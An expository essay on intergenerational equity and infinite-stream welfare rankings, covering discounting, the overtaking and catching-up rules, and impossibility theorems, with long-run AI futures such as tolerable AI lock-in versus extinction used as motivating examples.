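# Ranking long-run AI futures when some of them cannot be compared

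## Streams of value and the overtaking rule

Comparing long-run futures means ranking possible courses of civilisation that have no fixed end. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1920s, at first to decide how much a nation should save, and they call the field intergenerational equity. Philosophers later met the same problem when comparing worlds with infinitely many people. Advanced AI raises new cases. For example, AI systems might come to govern permanently, with life under them tolerable but never good. We might want to compare that future with human extinction, or with a future that alternates forever between good ages and terrible ones. The standard method for endless futures can make the first comparison once someone has decided what an empty world is worth. It cannot make the second for some versions of the alternating future, even with more precise measurement.

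### From a future to a stream

A trajectory, the course civilisation takes over the long run, can be modelled as a stream, an endless sequence x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in which each number is the value realised in one period, such as a year or a generation. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) takes each number to be the average well-being of one generation, holds the population fixed and ignores how well-being is spread within a generation. Other choices are possible, but some choice has to be made before streams can be ranked, and it involves much of the ethical judgement. Someone has to decide how much the loss of self-government lowers a period's number, and what number to give an empty period, one in which nobody is alive. Here, empty periods are given zero.

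With finitely many periods, one could add up the numbers and compare totals. This fails for endless streams. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those of (2, 2, 2, …) are 2, 4, 6 and so on. Both grow without limit, so both sums are infinite and the two streams come out equal, even though the second is better at all times, as Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*. Averages do separate these two streams, but (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) have the same long-run average, so comparing averages ignores the loss of a whole period's value.

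The infinite case matters even if civilisation will probably end. Ord notes that infinities arise unless one is absolutely sure the future is finite, and that they can arise even then. If the yearly risk of extinction keeps falling, the expected length of the future can be infinite even though every possible future ends. Planning only up to a distant horizon does not avoid the problem either. The planner must still decide what to leave behind on the last day, and *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) explains that this requires a view about the value of what comes after.

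### Why Ramsey would not discount

Discounting reduces the weight given to welfare by a constant factor for each period of delay. If the values in a stream are bounded, their discounted sum is finite, so any two streams can be compared by their sums.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Ramsey (1928) later called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the starting point for the economics of the long run. The economist Roy Harrod criticized the practice more harshly twenty years later. In a 1965 paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans read Ramsey and Harrod as accepting only equal weights for all generations.

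Ramsey's own record is more mixed than his famous phrase suggests. In the second half of his paper, he worked out the consequences of a discount rate at which welfare today counts twice as much as welfare a century from now and four times as much as welfare two centuries from now. Over ten thousand years, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. In an earlier after-dinner talk, he had put the present value of the far future at almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, whereas the paper concerned the rate a society should use.

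The best argument for discounting is that giving all generations equal weight can require early ones to save enormous sums for later ones. In Ramsey's own illustration of his saving rule, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the values Nicholas Stern used for climate policy, including a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, to a simple growth model with a 5 per cent return on investment, and finds that society should save 98 per cent of output. Koopmans thought that denying distant generations a permanently higher standard of living to spare the present one was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". Kenneth Arrow similarly argued that no generation should have to save so much.

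In the same model, however, even without discounting, the optimal saving rate drops to 67 per cent under William Cline's slightly stronger assumption about how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. So part of the excess saving comes from how the model values consumption, and changing that valuation can reduce it without discounting anyone's welfare for coming later. Extinction risk enters an expected sum exactly as a discount rate would, but it makes later welfare less likely without reducing its value.

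Lauwers illustrates the effect of discounting on the far future with a society that lives off a forest. The society can cut at a sustainable rate and get 0.25 in every period for ever. Or it can hold back at 0.1 per period, then cut at full capacity and get 1 per period for equally long, after which the forest is gone and every later period is worth zero. If each phase lasts a hundred periods and the discount rate is about 0.8 per cent per period, the second plan scores 0.3025 and the sustainable plan 0.25, on a scale where a constant stream's score equals its value per period. Lowering the discount rate doesn't avoid this result, because the second plan scores higher again if both phases are made long enough. Anyone who thinks a permanent modest future is better than a boom followed by nothing has reason to look for another method.

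Ramsey's substitute was to measure from the top. He assumed a maximum attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and added up the amounts by which each moment falls short of it. If society approaches Bliss fast enough the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest. With shortfalls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 1. This is neat, but it does nothing for futures that never come near Bliss. If Bliss is 10, a civilisation stuck at 5 and a civilisation stuck at 4 both have infinite shortfalls, and permanent mediocrity is exactly the kind of case that AI lock-in raises. (A lock-in is an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power persist indefinitely.)

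### Ties and gaps

The Pareto principle can rank some futures without summing their values. It says that a future becomes better if its value rises in some period and falls in none. So (1, 1, 1, …) is better than (0, 1, 1, …). But (2, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) are each ahead in one period, so Pareto alone cannot order them. It therefore gives a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unordered, rather than a complete ranking, which orders every pair.

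Finite anonymity, the requirement that swapping the values of finitely many periods leaves a future equally good, closes that gap. It captures Ramsey's view that dates should not matter. By a swap, (2, 0, 0, …) is exactly as good as (0, 2, 0, …), which is better than (0, 1, 0, …) by Pareto, so (2, 0, 0, …) is also better than (0, 1, 0, …). The requirement is limited to finitely many periods because, as Lauwers shows, some infinite rearrangements turn a stream into one that is better in every period, and no ranking that respects Pareto can treat the two streams as equally good.

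The combination of Pareto and finite anonymity, known as the Suppes–Sen grading principle, is still only a partial ranking. It does not rank (3, 0, 0, …) against (1, 1, 0, …), because no reordering of the periods makes either stream at least as high as the other in every period. The two streams are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, even the smallest improvement to one would make it better than the other, but raising the 3 to 3.1 still leaves them unranked.

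Adding the numbers would settle the matter, 3 against 2, but only if the scale is cardinal. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only which level is higher, so someone could just as well relabel the levels 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 2 and 3. The totals would then be 3 and 4, reversing the ranking. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, so the step from 0 to 3 is three times the step from 0 to 1. The only permitted relabellings multiply every number by the same positive constant, add the same constant to every number, or do both, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Summing welfare over time requires a cardinal scale, so critics who doubt that whole ages of civilisation can be measured on one will reject this method.

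### Running totals in place of infinite sums

The way out came in the 1960s. von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, stopped asking for the total at infinity and compared the totals at every finite date. Write the running difference between streams x and y as

D(t) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) − (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ).

The overtaking rule, in the strict form that Ord gives, is then:

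x is better than y if and only if there is a period T such that D(t) > 0 for every t > T.

One stream is better than another if, from some period on, its running total is always higher. It no longer matters whether either sum converges. For (2, 2, 2, …) against (1, 1, 1, …), the running difference D(t) is 1, 2, 3, …, so the first stream is better. For (1, 1, 1, …) against (0, 1, 1, …), D(t) is always 1, so the first stream is again better, and the single lost period counts. The rule respects Pareto because a gain in one period, with no loss elsewhere, stays in the running difference permanently. After a finite set of swaps, D(t) is exactly zero once the last swapped period has passed, and the two streams count as equally good.

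The forest makes a good test, because the lead changes hands.

| Up to period | Total, felling | Total, sustainable | D(t), sustainable minus felling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 200 | 110 | 50 | −60 |
| 440 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 441 | 110 | 110.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 250 | 140 |

The sustainable plan starts ahead, falls behind during the felling, catches up at period 440, and then leads by a margin that grows each period. The overtaking rule therefore ranks it higher, reversing the ranking under discounting.

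The comparison between permanent mediocre rule by AI and a brilliant age that ends in extinction has the same structure. Mediocre rule ranks higher if a period under it is worth more than an empty period. If it is worth less, D(t) eventually falls below zero and keeps falling, so the brilliant age ranks higher. Adding a constant to every value on the scale doesn't change the ranking, because the constant cancels out of D(t). The ranking depends only on whether a period under mediocre rule is worth more or less than an empty one, which is a moral judgement that the overtaking rule takes as given.

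The catching-up rule is a close relative. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, credit it to the economist David Gale; Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, trace both rules to von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi. In symbols:

x is at least as good as y if and only if lim inf D(t) ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

The "lim inf", or lower limit, is the lowest level that the running difference keeps returning to or getting close to, however late one looks. So x is at least as good as y if, for any margin, however small, x's running total eventually stops falling behind y's by more than that margin. In that case x is better than y, unless y is also at least as good as x, which makes them equally good.

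The two rules can disagree when one stream always stays ahead but its lead shrinks towards zero. Take x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and y = (0, 1/2, 1/4, …), which is the same stream delayed by one period. The lead of x in the running total is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Under overtaking, x is better because it is always ahead. Under catching-up, the two are equally good, which is more sensible because both streams add up to 1.

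Definitions of overtaking vary, so it is also worth checking which one a paper uses. Jonsson and Voorneveld state it with "at least as high" in place of "higher", which can change the ranking. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the running difference alternates between 1 and 0. The first stream is better under their version, as it is under catching-up, but the strict version does not rank the pair.

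### Incomparable streams and actual futures

Both rules leave some pairs of streams unranked, because the running difference between two streams can keep crossing zero by amounts that do not shrink toward zero. Theorems from the past two decades show that no explicit complete ranking can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey 2024) surveys a range of criteria, including overtaking, that economists have proposed in response.

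One example is enough to prove that the overtaking rule cannot compare some streams, but it does not show that any choice about AI involves such streams. To show that, someone would have to take futures that people could actually bring about, assign defensible numbers to their periods, and demonstrate that the running difference never settles on one side of zero. A comparison of mediocre rule with extinction does not meet this condition, because the running difference settles as soon as the two levels differ. An endless alternation of good and bad ages might meet it, depending on how long the ages last and how good and bad they are. Even if some AI futures are incomparable, this may not affect what people should do, because they choose between probabilities of many futures and seldom between two known streams. An incomplete rule may also still narrow the choice. Asheim and colleagues argue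 that two other incomplete rules, one that adds up welfare and one that gives priority to the worst-off generation, may each pick out a small set of best or unbeaten streams from those available.

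## Which pairs of futures the rule ranks

To check whether D(t), the running difference between two streams, eventually stays on one side of zero, we can ignore its early values and look only at the range it keeps covering forever.

### The interval of the running difference

The bottom of that range, L, is the lower limit used in the catching-up rule. The top, U, is the upper limit, the highest level that D(t) keeps returning to or getting close to, however late one looks. If D(t) runs 9, −4, 2, 5, 2, 5, 2, 5 and so on, then L is 2 and U is 5, and the opening 9 and −4 make no difference. Either limit can be infinite. In the forest example, D(t) grows without bound, so both limits are plus infinity, and the interval counts as lying above zero.

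In most cases, the position of this interval determines whether the rules rank the pair and which stream is better. If the whole interval lies above zero, the first stream eventually stays ahead by some fixed margin and is better under both rules. If it lies entirely below zero, the first stream is worse under both. If zero lies strictly inside the interval, each stream repeatedly moves ahead by a margin that does not shrink to zero, and neither rule ranks the pair.

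Catching-up and overtaking rank futures differently only when L or U is exactly zero. Catching-up depends only on L and U, while overtaking also depends on whether D(t) touches or crosses zero as t increases.

| Interval from L to U | Catching-up | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | First better | First better |
| Below zero | Second better | Second better |
| Zero strictly inside | Unranked | Unranked |
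| L = 0, U above zero | First better | First better if D(t) stays above zero from some period on, otherwise unranked |
| U = 0, L below zero | Second better | Second better if D(t) stays below zero from some period on, otherwise unranked |
| L = U = 0 | Equally good | First better if D(t) stays positive, second better if it stays negative, equally good if it stays at exactly zero, otherwise unranked |

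The "at least as high" version of overtaking in Jonsson and Voorneveld is a third rule. Nakamura's *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) both call it catching-up, a name this report uses for the lower-limit rule. The two rules differ when the first stream keeps falling behind by ever smaller amounts. If D(t) alternates between 1 and −1/t, the lower limit is zero and the first stream is better under the lower-limit rule, but the third rule leaves the pair unranked.

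### Three alternating pairs

The first test pair repeats the earlier comparison of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Its D(t) alternates between 1 and 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. Because the lower end is exactly zero, catching-up ranks the first stream higher but overtaking leaves the pair unranked.

Asheim and colleagues distrust the catching-up answer and would rather leave the pair incomparable. Swapping each odd period with the even period after it, in both streams at once, turns each stream into the other. The ranking therefore flips, even though the same pairs of values are still matched. Their second rearrangement moves period 2 to the front, every other even period two places earlier and every odd period two places later. The pair becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), and D(t) is now −1, −2, −1, −2 and so on. The interval lies wholly below zero,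 so even the strict overtaking rule ranks the second stream higher. The objection seems weaker when positions in the sequence stand for periods of history, which have a natural order, than when they stand for people or places, which come in no particular order.

The second pair is (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), each repeated forever. Now the streams alternate in which one has its 1 first, so D(t) repeats 1, 0, −1, 0. The interval runs from −1 to 1 with zero strictly inside, so neither rule ranks the pair. Better measurement would not help, because every value in both streams is known exactly.

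In the third pair the streams again take turns at 1 and 0, but each turn lasts twice as long as the one before.

| Block | Length | Stream at 1 | Last period t | D(t) | D(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Second | 3 | −1 | −0.333 |
| 3 | 4 | First | 7 | 3 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 8 | Second | 15 | −5 | −0.333 |
| 5 | 16 | First | 31 | 11 | 0.355 |
| 6 | 32 | Second | 63 | −21 | −0.333 |

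After n blocks, the running difference is (1 − (−2)ⁿ)/3. The first stream leads from period 5 to period 9, the second from 11 to 19, the first from 21 to 41, and the second from 43 to 83. Each lead lasts roughly twice as long as the previous one and grows roughly twice as large. L is minus infinity and U is plus infinity, so the interval between them contains every real number.

If we compare the first of these streams with a constant stream of 1/2, D(t) follows the same pattern at half the size, with values of 1/2, −1/2, 3/2, −5/2 and so on at the block ends. A future that alternates between ever longer good and bad ages can therefore be incomparable with one that stays middling forever, such as a tolerable lock-in.

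### What a one-off bonus can do

If the first stream receives a bonus of b in a single period, D(t) is higher by b from that period on, so the interval moves up by b and keeps its width. The effect is the same whenever the bonus arrives, and also if it arrives in instalments that add up to b and eventually stop.

In the first pair, any bonus to the first stream, however small, moves the whole interval above zero, and overtaking then agrees with catching-up that the first stream is better. Jonsson and Voorneveld work out the case in which the second stream's opening 0 becomes some number c, which moves the interval to run from −c to 1 − c. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, neither rule ranks the pair. So a bonus of 0.01 is enough to stop catching-up from favouring the first stream, but the second is not better under either rule until c reaches 1. When c is exactly 1, D(t) runs 0, −1, 0, −1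 and so on, and the second stream is better under catching-up but not yet under overtaking.

The second pair's interval has zero in the middle, 1 above its lower end, so a bonus to the first stream must be at least 1 to rank the pair. With a bonus of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the pair stays unranked. With a bonus of exactly 1 in the first period, D(t) is 2, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so catching-up ranks the pair but overtaking does not. Any larger bonus ranks the first stream higher under both rules. By symmetry, a bonus larger than 1 to the second stream ranks that stream higher.

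No finite bonus or penalty settles the third pair, because the swings between the two streams double each time and eventually exceed any fixed amount. With a bonus of 100 at the start, the first stream leads until period 782 but is 241 behind by period 1,023. A bonus of a million delays the first reversal to the twenty-second block, which ends a little before period 4.2 million. After that, the two streams keep trading places as before.

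This also happens if the blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on instead of doubling. D(t) at the block ends is then 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, and these swings also outgrow any bonus. The same numbers are the running totals of the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which Ord uses as an example of a badly behaved sum. Ord's method assigns infinite totals to such series and leaves it indeterminate whether this one's total is above zero. Yet adding 7 to one of its terms raises the total by exactly 7. Likewise, a stream with a bonus of 7 is better than the same stream without it by exactly 7, even if neither version can be ranked against some third stream.

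### A lasting gap in average value

A permanent improvement behaves quite differently from a one-off bonus. The main positive result about the overtaking rule is the following.

The first stream overtakes the second if there are a number m > 0 and a period T such that D(t)/t > m for every t > T.

Multiplying both sides by t gives D(t) > mt, which is above zero for every t > T, as the rule requires. Since mt grows without limit, D(t) does too. The interval is therefore at plus infinity, and adding any finite bonus to the second stream leaves it there.

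The ratio D(t)/t is the average value of the first stream up to period t minus that of the second. A stream's long-run average, or Cesàro average, is the number that its average up to period t approaches as t grows. Nakamura notes that some bounded streams have no long-run average. If both streams have one and the first stream's is higher by g, then D(t)/t approaches g. From some period on it exceeds g/2, so the result applies with m = g/2. The rule therefore ranks any two streams whose long-run averages differ, however small the difference and however badly the stream with the higher average starts.

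For example, suppose one stream is 5 worse than another in each of the first thousand periods and 0.01 better in every period after that. At period 1,000 it is 5,000 behind. It draws level at period 501,000 and is ahead from the next period on. Readers who sided with Koopmans against unlimited saving will probably count this against the rule, since it makes a permanent gain of a hundredth of a unit per period worth any finite sacrifice. But switching from overtaking to another undiscounted rule may not remove the problem. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2014), in *Utilitarianism for infinite utility streams*, give an axiom that is enough to separate streams with different long-run averages. According to Nakamura, they showed in 2015 that every complete ranking with several such properties puts the stream with the higher average strictly first.

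The result holds even if neither stream has a long-run average. In the third pair, the average of the first stream moves back and forth between about one third and two thirds forever. If a second version of that stream is higher by 0.1 in every period, D(t)/t between the two versions is always 0.1, so the higher version is better.

A large enough permanent rise can also make the third pair rankable. D(t)/t falls to exactly −1/3 at the end of every block in which the second stream is at 1, and it never goes lower. Raising the first stream by more than 1/3 in every period therefore makes it better, while a smaller rise leaves the pair unranked. With blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, any permanent rise is enough, even though no finite bonus is. The swings in D(t) still grow without limit, but the number of periods grows faster, so D(t)/t shrinks to zero.

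If an unranked pair has long-run averages, those averages are therefore equal. In the second pair, both are 1/2. For streams that repeat, one full cycle is enough to settle the question, as a step in the proof by Jonsson and Voorneveld shows. If the differences over the cycle don't sum to zero, D(t) goes to plus or minus infinity and the pair is ranked. If they do, D(t) repeats, and L and U are its lowest and highest values within one cycle.

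Two streams with the same long-run average can still be ranked. Ord describes a stream worth 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and worth 0 in all other periods. Compared with a stream of zeros, its running difference reaches 10 at period 100 and 100 at period 10,000, and it keeps growing, so the stream is better under both rules. Its long-run average is still zero because the good periods become so rare.

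How often the rule leaves a pair unranked depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. Suppose every value in both streams is drawn independently from the same probability distribution over a bounded range. D(t) is then a random walk, and with probability 1 it goes arbitrarily far above zero and arbitrarily far below it, so the rule ranks almost none of these pairs. If the draws for one stream have even a slightly higher mean, the long-run averages differ and the rule ranks almost all pairs. The first result comes more from the use of running totals than from the requirement to treat periods alike, since *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that some other ranking that respects Pareto and treats periods alike strictly orders almost all pairs.

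### Cardinal scales for some groups of streams

Sometimes D(t) settles down to a single finite number, and the interval shrinks to a point. Asheim and colleagues give a good example:

x = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …)

y = (0, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32, …)

Both totals are infinite. x is higher by 1 in the first period, and y is higher in every later period, by 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to only 1/2. x's cumulative lead, D(t), is therefore 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. So x is better, and it makes sense to say that it is better by 1/2.

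Let d(x, y) be the number that D(t) settles towards, when there is one. Under catching-up, x is better than y if d(x, y) is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. Jonsson and Voorneveld call this the Total Utility property. The earlier example of a stream delayed by one period showed that overtaking lacks this property, so what follows uses catching-up.

Say that two streams belong to the same family if the running difference between them settles towards a finite number. For any three streams, the running difference between x and z equals the one between x and y plus the one between y and z. The limits therefore add up in the same way:

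d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z).

So if x shares a family with y, and y with z, then x shares a family with z, and every stream belongs to exactly one family. We can take any member r of a family as a reference point and give each member x the score u(x) = d(x, r). Then u(x) − u(y) = d(x, y), so the better stream always has the higher score. A cardinal scale allows two kinds of change to its scores, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Here, choosing another reference point adds the same constant to every score, and measuring each period in units half as large doubles every score.

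If y from the example is the reference point, y scores 0 and x scores 1/2. A third stream, x with a one-off bonus of 1, scores 3/2. The third stream is therefore better than x by twice as much as x is better than y, even though all three totals are infinite. The futures in which civilisation ends all belong to another family, because empty periods count as zero. Their scores can be their ordinary totals.

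Ord says that anyone who wants differences or ratios between streams, not just their order, has to go beyond overtaking. That is right for streams in general, but within a family the running difference already gives the differences and the ratios between those differences.

The units of these scales come from the numbers assigned to single periods, and some critics doubt that whole ages of civilisation have such numbers. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, gives a partial answer, for futures that differ in only finitely many periods. Pivato starts from a ranking of futures that can be described in any terms, without numbers, and assumes that it orders every pair of this kind. The ranking must also meet two conditions. Rearranging finitely many periods must leave a future equally good, and periods in which two futures are alike must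 not affect how they compare. Pivato proves that any such ranking is equivalent to giving each kind of period a value and ordering these futures by the sum of the differences in value. So for these comparisons nobody has to start by assuming a scale for adding up values, because one can be derived from the ranking.

However, the values may not be ordinary numbers. The leximin rule, which compares the worst-off positions first and then the next worst-off, meets both of Pivato's conditions. But under leximin, an improvement for someone badly off outweighs any number of improvements for people better off, and no assignment of real numbers can reproduce that. Getting real numbers takes a further assumption, the Archimedean condition, which is roughly that any improvement, repeated in enough periods, is at least as good as any other improvement confined to finitely many periods. Critics of cardinal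 scales can therefore name the condition they reject. Someone who thinks no amount of mild comfort could make up for an age of torture would reject the Archimedean condition, while someone who thinks the value of an age depends on what came before it would reject the condition about periods that are alike.

The rule can also rank streams from different families, depending on the interval between them. If D(t) between a member of one family and a member of another goes to plus infinity, every member of the first family is better than every member of the second, because replacing a stream with another from its family shifts D(t) by only a finite amount in the long run. In the second test pair, the ranking depends on which members are compared. Take a stream that scores a points above (1, 0, 0, 1, …) in its own family, and another that scores b points above (0, 1, 1, 0, …) in its own. The interval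 between them runs from a − b − 1 to a − b + 1, so the first is better if a is more than 1 above b, the second is better if b is more than 1 above a, and neither is better if a and b differ by less than 1. In the third test pair, the rule cannot rank any member of one family against any member of the other, although the difference between any two streams in the same family has an exact size.

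## Why no single utility can fill the gaps

One way to fill the gaps in a rule that leaves some streams unranked would be to give every stream one number, its utility, and rank streams by that number, since any two real numbers can be compared. Several theorems present obstacles to this. They concern three different failures, not a general inability to compare endless futures. A ranking may leave pairs unordered. It may have no utility, meaning that no assignment of real numbers gives better streams higher numbers and equally good streams the same number. Or it may be impossible to write down. A ranking can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

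| Ranking | Orders every pair | Has a utility | Can be written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of bounded values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary order on a square | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | No | No | Yes |
| Svensson's complete rankings | Yes | No | No |

The Pareto criterion by itself can be respected by a utility function. The discounted sum is one example, because it rises whenever one period improves and none gets worse. But the sum also ranks pairs that the criterion leaves open, and the criterion doesn't justify those extra rankings.

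*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) uses a standard example, the dictionary order, to show that a complete ranking can lack a utility. The order compares points in a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties, so anyone can apply it in a few seconds. For every number t between 0 and 1, it ranks (t, 1) above (t, 0), so a utility would have to leave a gap between the numbers it assigns to these points. Gaps for different values of t can't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because all the fractions can be put in a list, while there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 to list.

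### Diamond's theorem on continuity

The first impossibility result for streams appeared in Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), which studied how far various assumptions about an endless future commit us to impatience. The theorem, which Diamond credited to Yaari, is that no complete ranking of streams with values from 0 to 1 in each period satisfies continuity, Pareto and finite anonymity together. A ranking is continuous if a strict preference survives all small enough changes to both streams, where the size of a change is the largest difference it makes in any one period.

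The delayed stream from earlier shows what continuity requires. If we replace everything after the nth positive value in (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) with zeros, the shortened streams are finite rearrangements of each other, so they are equally good. They are also as close to the originals as we like when n is large enough. If one original were better than the other, continuity would therefore require the shortened streams to be ranked the same way for large n, which contradicts their being equally good. So a complete, continuous and finitely anonymous ranking must treat the originals as equally good. Catching-up does this, but strict overtaking does not.

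Continuity is the weak point of the theorem. Lauwers objects that whether a ranking is continuous depends on how we measure the distance between streams. If we count any two different streams as equally far apart, every ranking is continuous and the condition rules nothing out. Someone who wants to keep equal treatment could reasonably give up continuity and hope for a discontinuous utility.

### Basu and Mitra's theorem on utilities

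In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function, even a discontinuous one, can represent a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* that the proof needs only two possible values per period. Like the proof that the dictionary order has no utility function, it relies on there being only countably many fractions.

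List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and assign the nth fraction to period n. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is below r, and a 0 elsewhere. Let z(r) be x(r) with its first 0 raised to 1.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
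| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z(0.45) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a utility W exists. By Pareto, z(r) is better than x(r), so W(x(r)) is lower than W(z(r)), and there is a gap between them.

For any number s larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, and in all their periods x(s) has a 1 where x(r) has a 0. The stream z(r) may have one 1 that x(s) lacks. With r = 0.45 and s = 0.48, for instance, z(r) has a 1 in period 1 and x(s) doesn't, because 1/2 is above both numbers. But we can swap that 1 with a 0 in z(r) from a period where x(s) has a 1. The swapped stream is exactly as good as z(r) by finite anonymity, and x(s) is better than the swapped stream by Pareto. So W(z(r)) is below W(x(s)), and the gap for r ends before the gap for s begins.

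Every real number between 0 and 1 now has its own gap, each gap contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions. (The last step needs utilities to be real numbers, which is why some people turn to larger number systems such as the hyperreals.)

The proof assumes only that the utility rises with every Pareto improvement and stays the same under finite swaps, not that the ranking is complete. Gorno and Monteiro therefore read the theorem as a fact about the Suppes–Sen principle, a very incomplete ranking that still has no utility. So a single utility already fails on the comparisons that the two principles settle, before anyone tries to fill the gaps.

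The impossibility does not depend on the weight that Pareto gives to a single period. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, suspected that one generation among infinitely many should be negligible, so they required only that the utility rise when infinitely many periods improve and at most finitely many get worse. They proved that no utility meets even this weaker condition. Their proof replaces z(r) with a stream that has infinitely many extra 1s, in periods whose fractions approach r from above, and the gaps reappear. When the only values are 0 and 1, overtaking ranks all pairs of streams that differ in the way the condition describes, because the running difference between them grows without limit. A utility that followed overtaking would therefore meet the condition, so none exists. Catching-up ranks the same pairs,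 so it has no utility either.

Weakening Pareto much further makes a utility possible in some cases. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) only require utility to rise when no period gets worse and all but finitely many get better. They prove that such a utility exists exactly when the possible values contain no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. Any finite scale meets this condition, but the full range from 0 to 1 does not, because it contains …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

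Their explicit utility, for levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, ranks streams with fewer periods at level 1 higher. If those counts are equal and finite, it compares the counts at level 2, and so on. It ignores everything above the lowest level that occurs infinitely often, so (1, 2, 1, 2, …) gets the same number as (1, 1, 1, …). Ranking a future that is better half the time forever no higher than one that never improves seems a very serious drawback to accept for the sake of having a utility.

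### Svensson's complete rankings

A ranking can be complete even if no single utility represents it. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that complete rankings satisfying Pareto and finite anonymity exist. The proof starts from the Suppes–Sen principle and applies a 1930 lemma of Szpilrajn's, which says that a ranking with gaps always has a complete extension that keeps its strict comparisons. The extension still satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity because it keeps every comparison in the original ranking.

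The idea behind the lemma is to pick an unranked pair, rank it one way, add whatever else transitivity then requires, and go on to the next pair. Nobody can work through uncountably many pairs this way, so the lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice. Under this axiom, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even without a rule for which member to pick.

Each unranked pair can be ranked either way. Some of Svensson's rankings put (3, 0, 0, …) above (1, 1, 0, …), and others put it below. The same happens if we start the extension from catching-up, which respects both principles. In the earlier test pair, where two streams trade places in blocks of doubling length, some extensions rank the first stream higher and others the second. All the extensions keep the comparisons of the rule we began with, but they share no others. Svensson's theorem therefore shows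 that the gaps can be filled, but gives no reason to fill them in one way rather than another.

Some people hold that for any two futures, one must be at least as good as the other, whether or not anyone can find out which. They can accept Pareto and finite anonymity without contradicting themselves.

They can't go much further towards impartiality, though. Suppose the ranking must also stay the same when we rearrange both streams in the same way, even if the rearrangement moves infinitely many periods. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations* calls this permutation invariance, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* proves that no complete ranking combines it with Pareto. The swap of odd and even periods described earlier exchanges (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so a complete ranking must rank them equally. Now raise period 2 of the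 first stream to 1 and lower period 2 of the second to 0. Each stream still has infinitely many 1s, exactly where the other has 0s, so some rearrangement exchanges the new streams and they must also rank equally. But the first stream has improved and the second has got worse, so by Pareto the first must now rank higher.

### Why nobody can write one down

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no complete ranking of Svensson's kind has an explicit description. Two quite different proofs followed.

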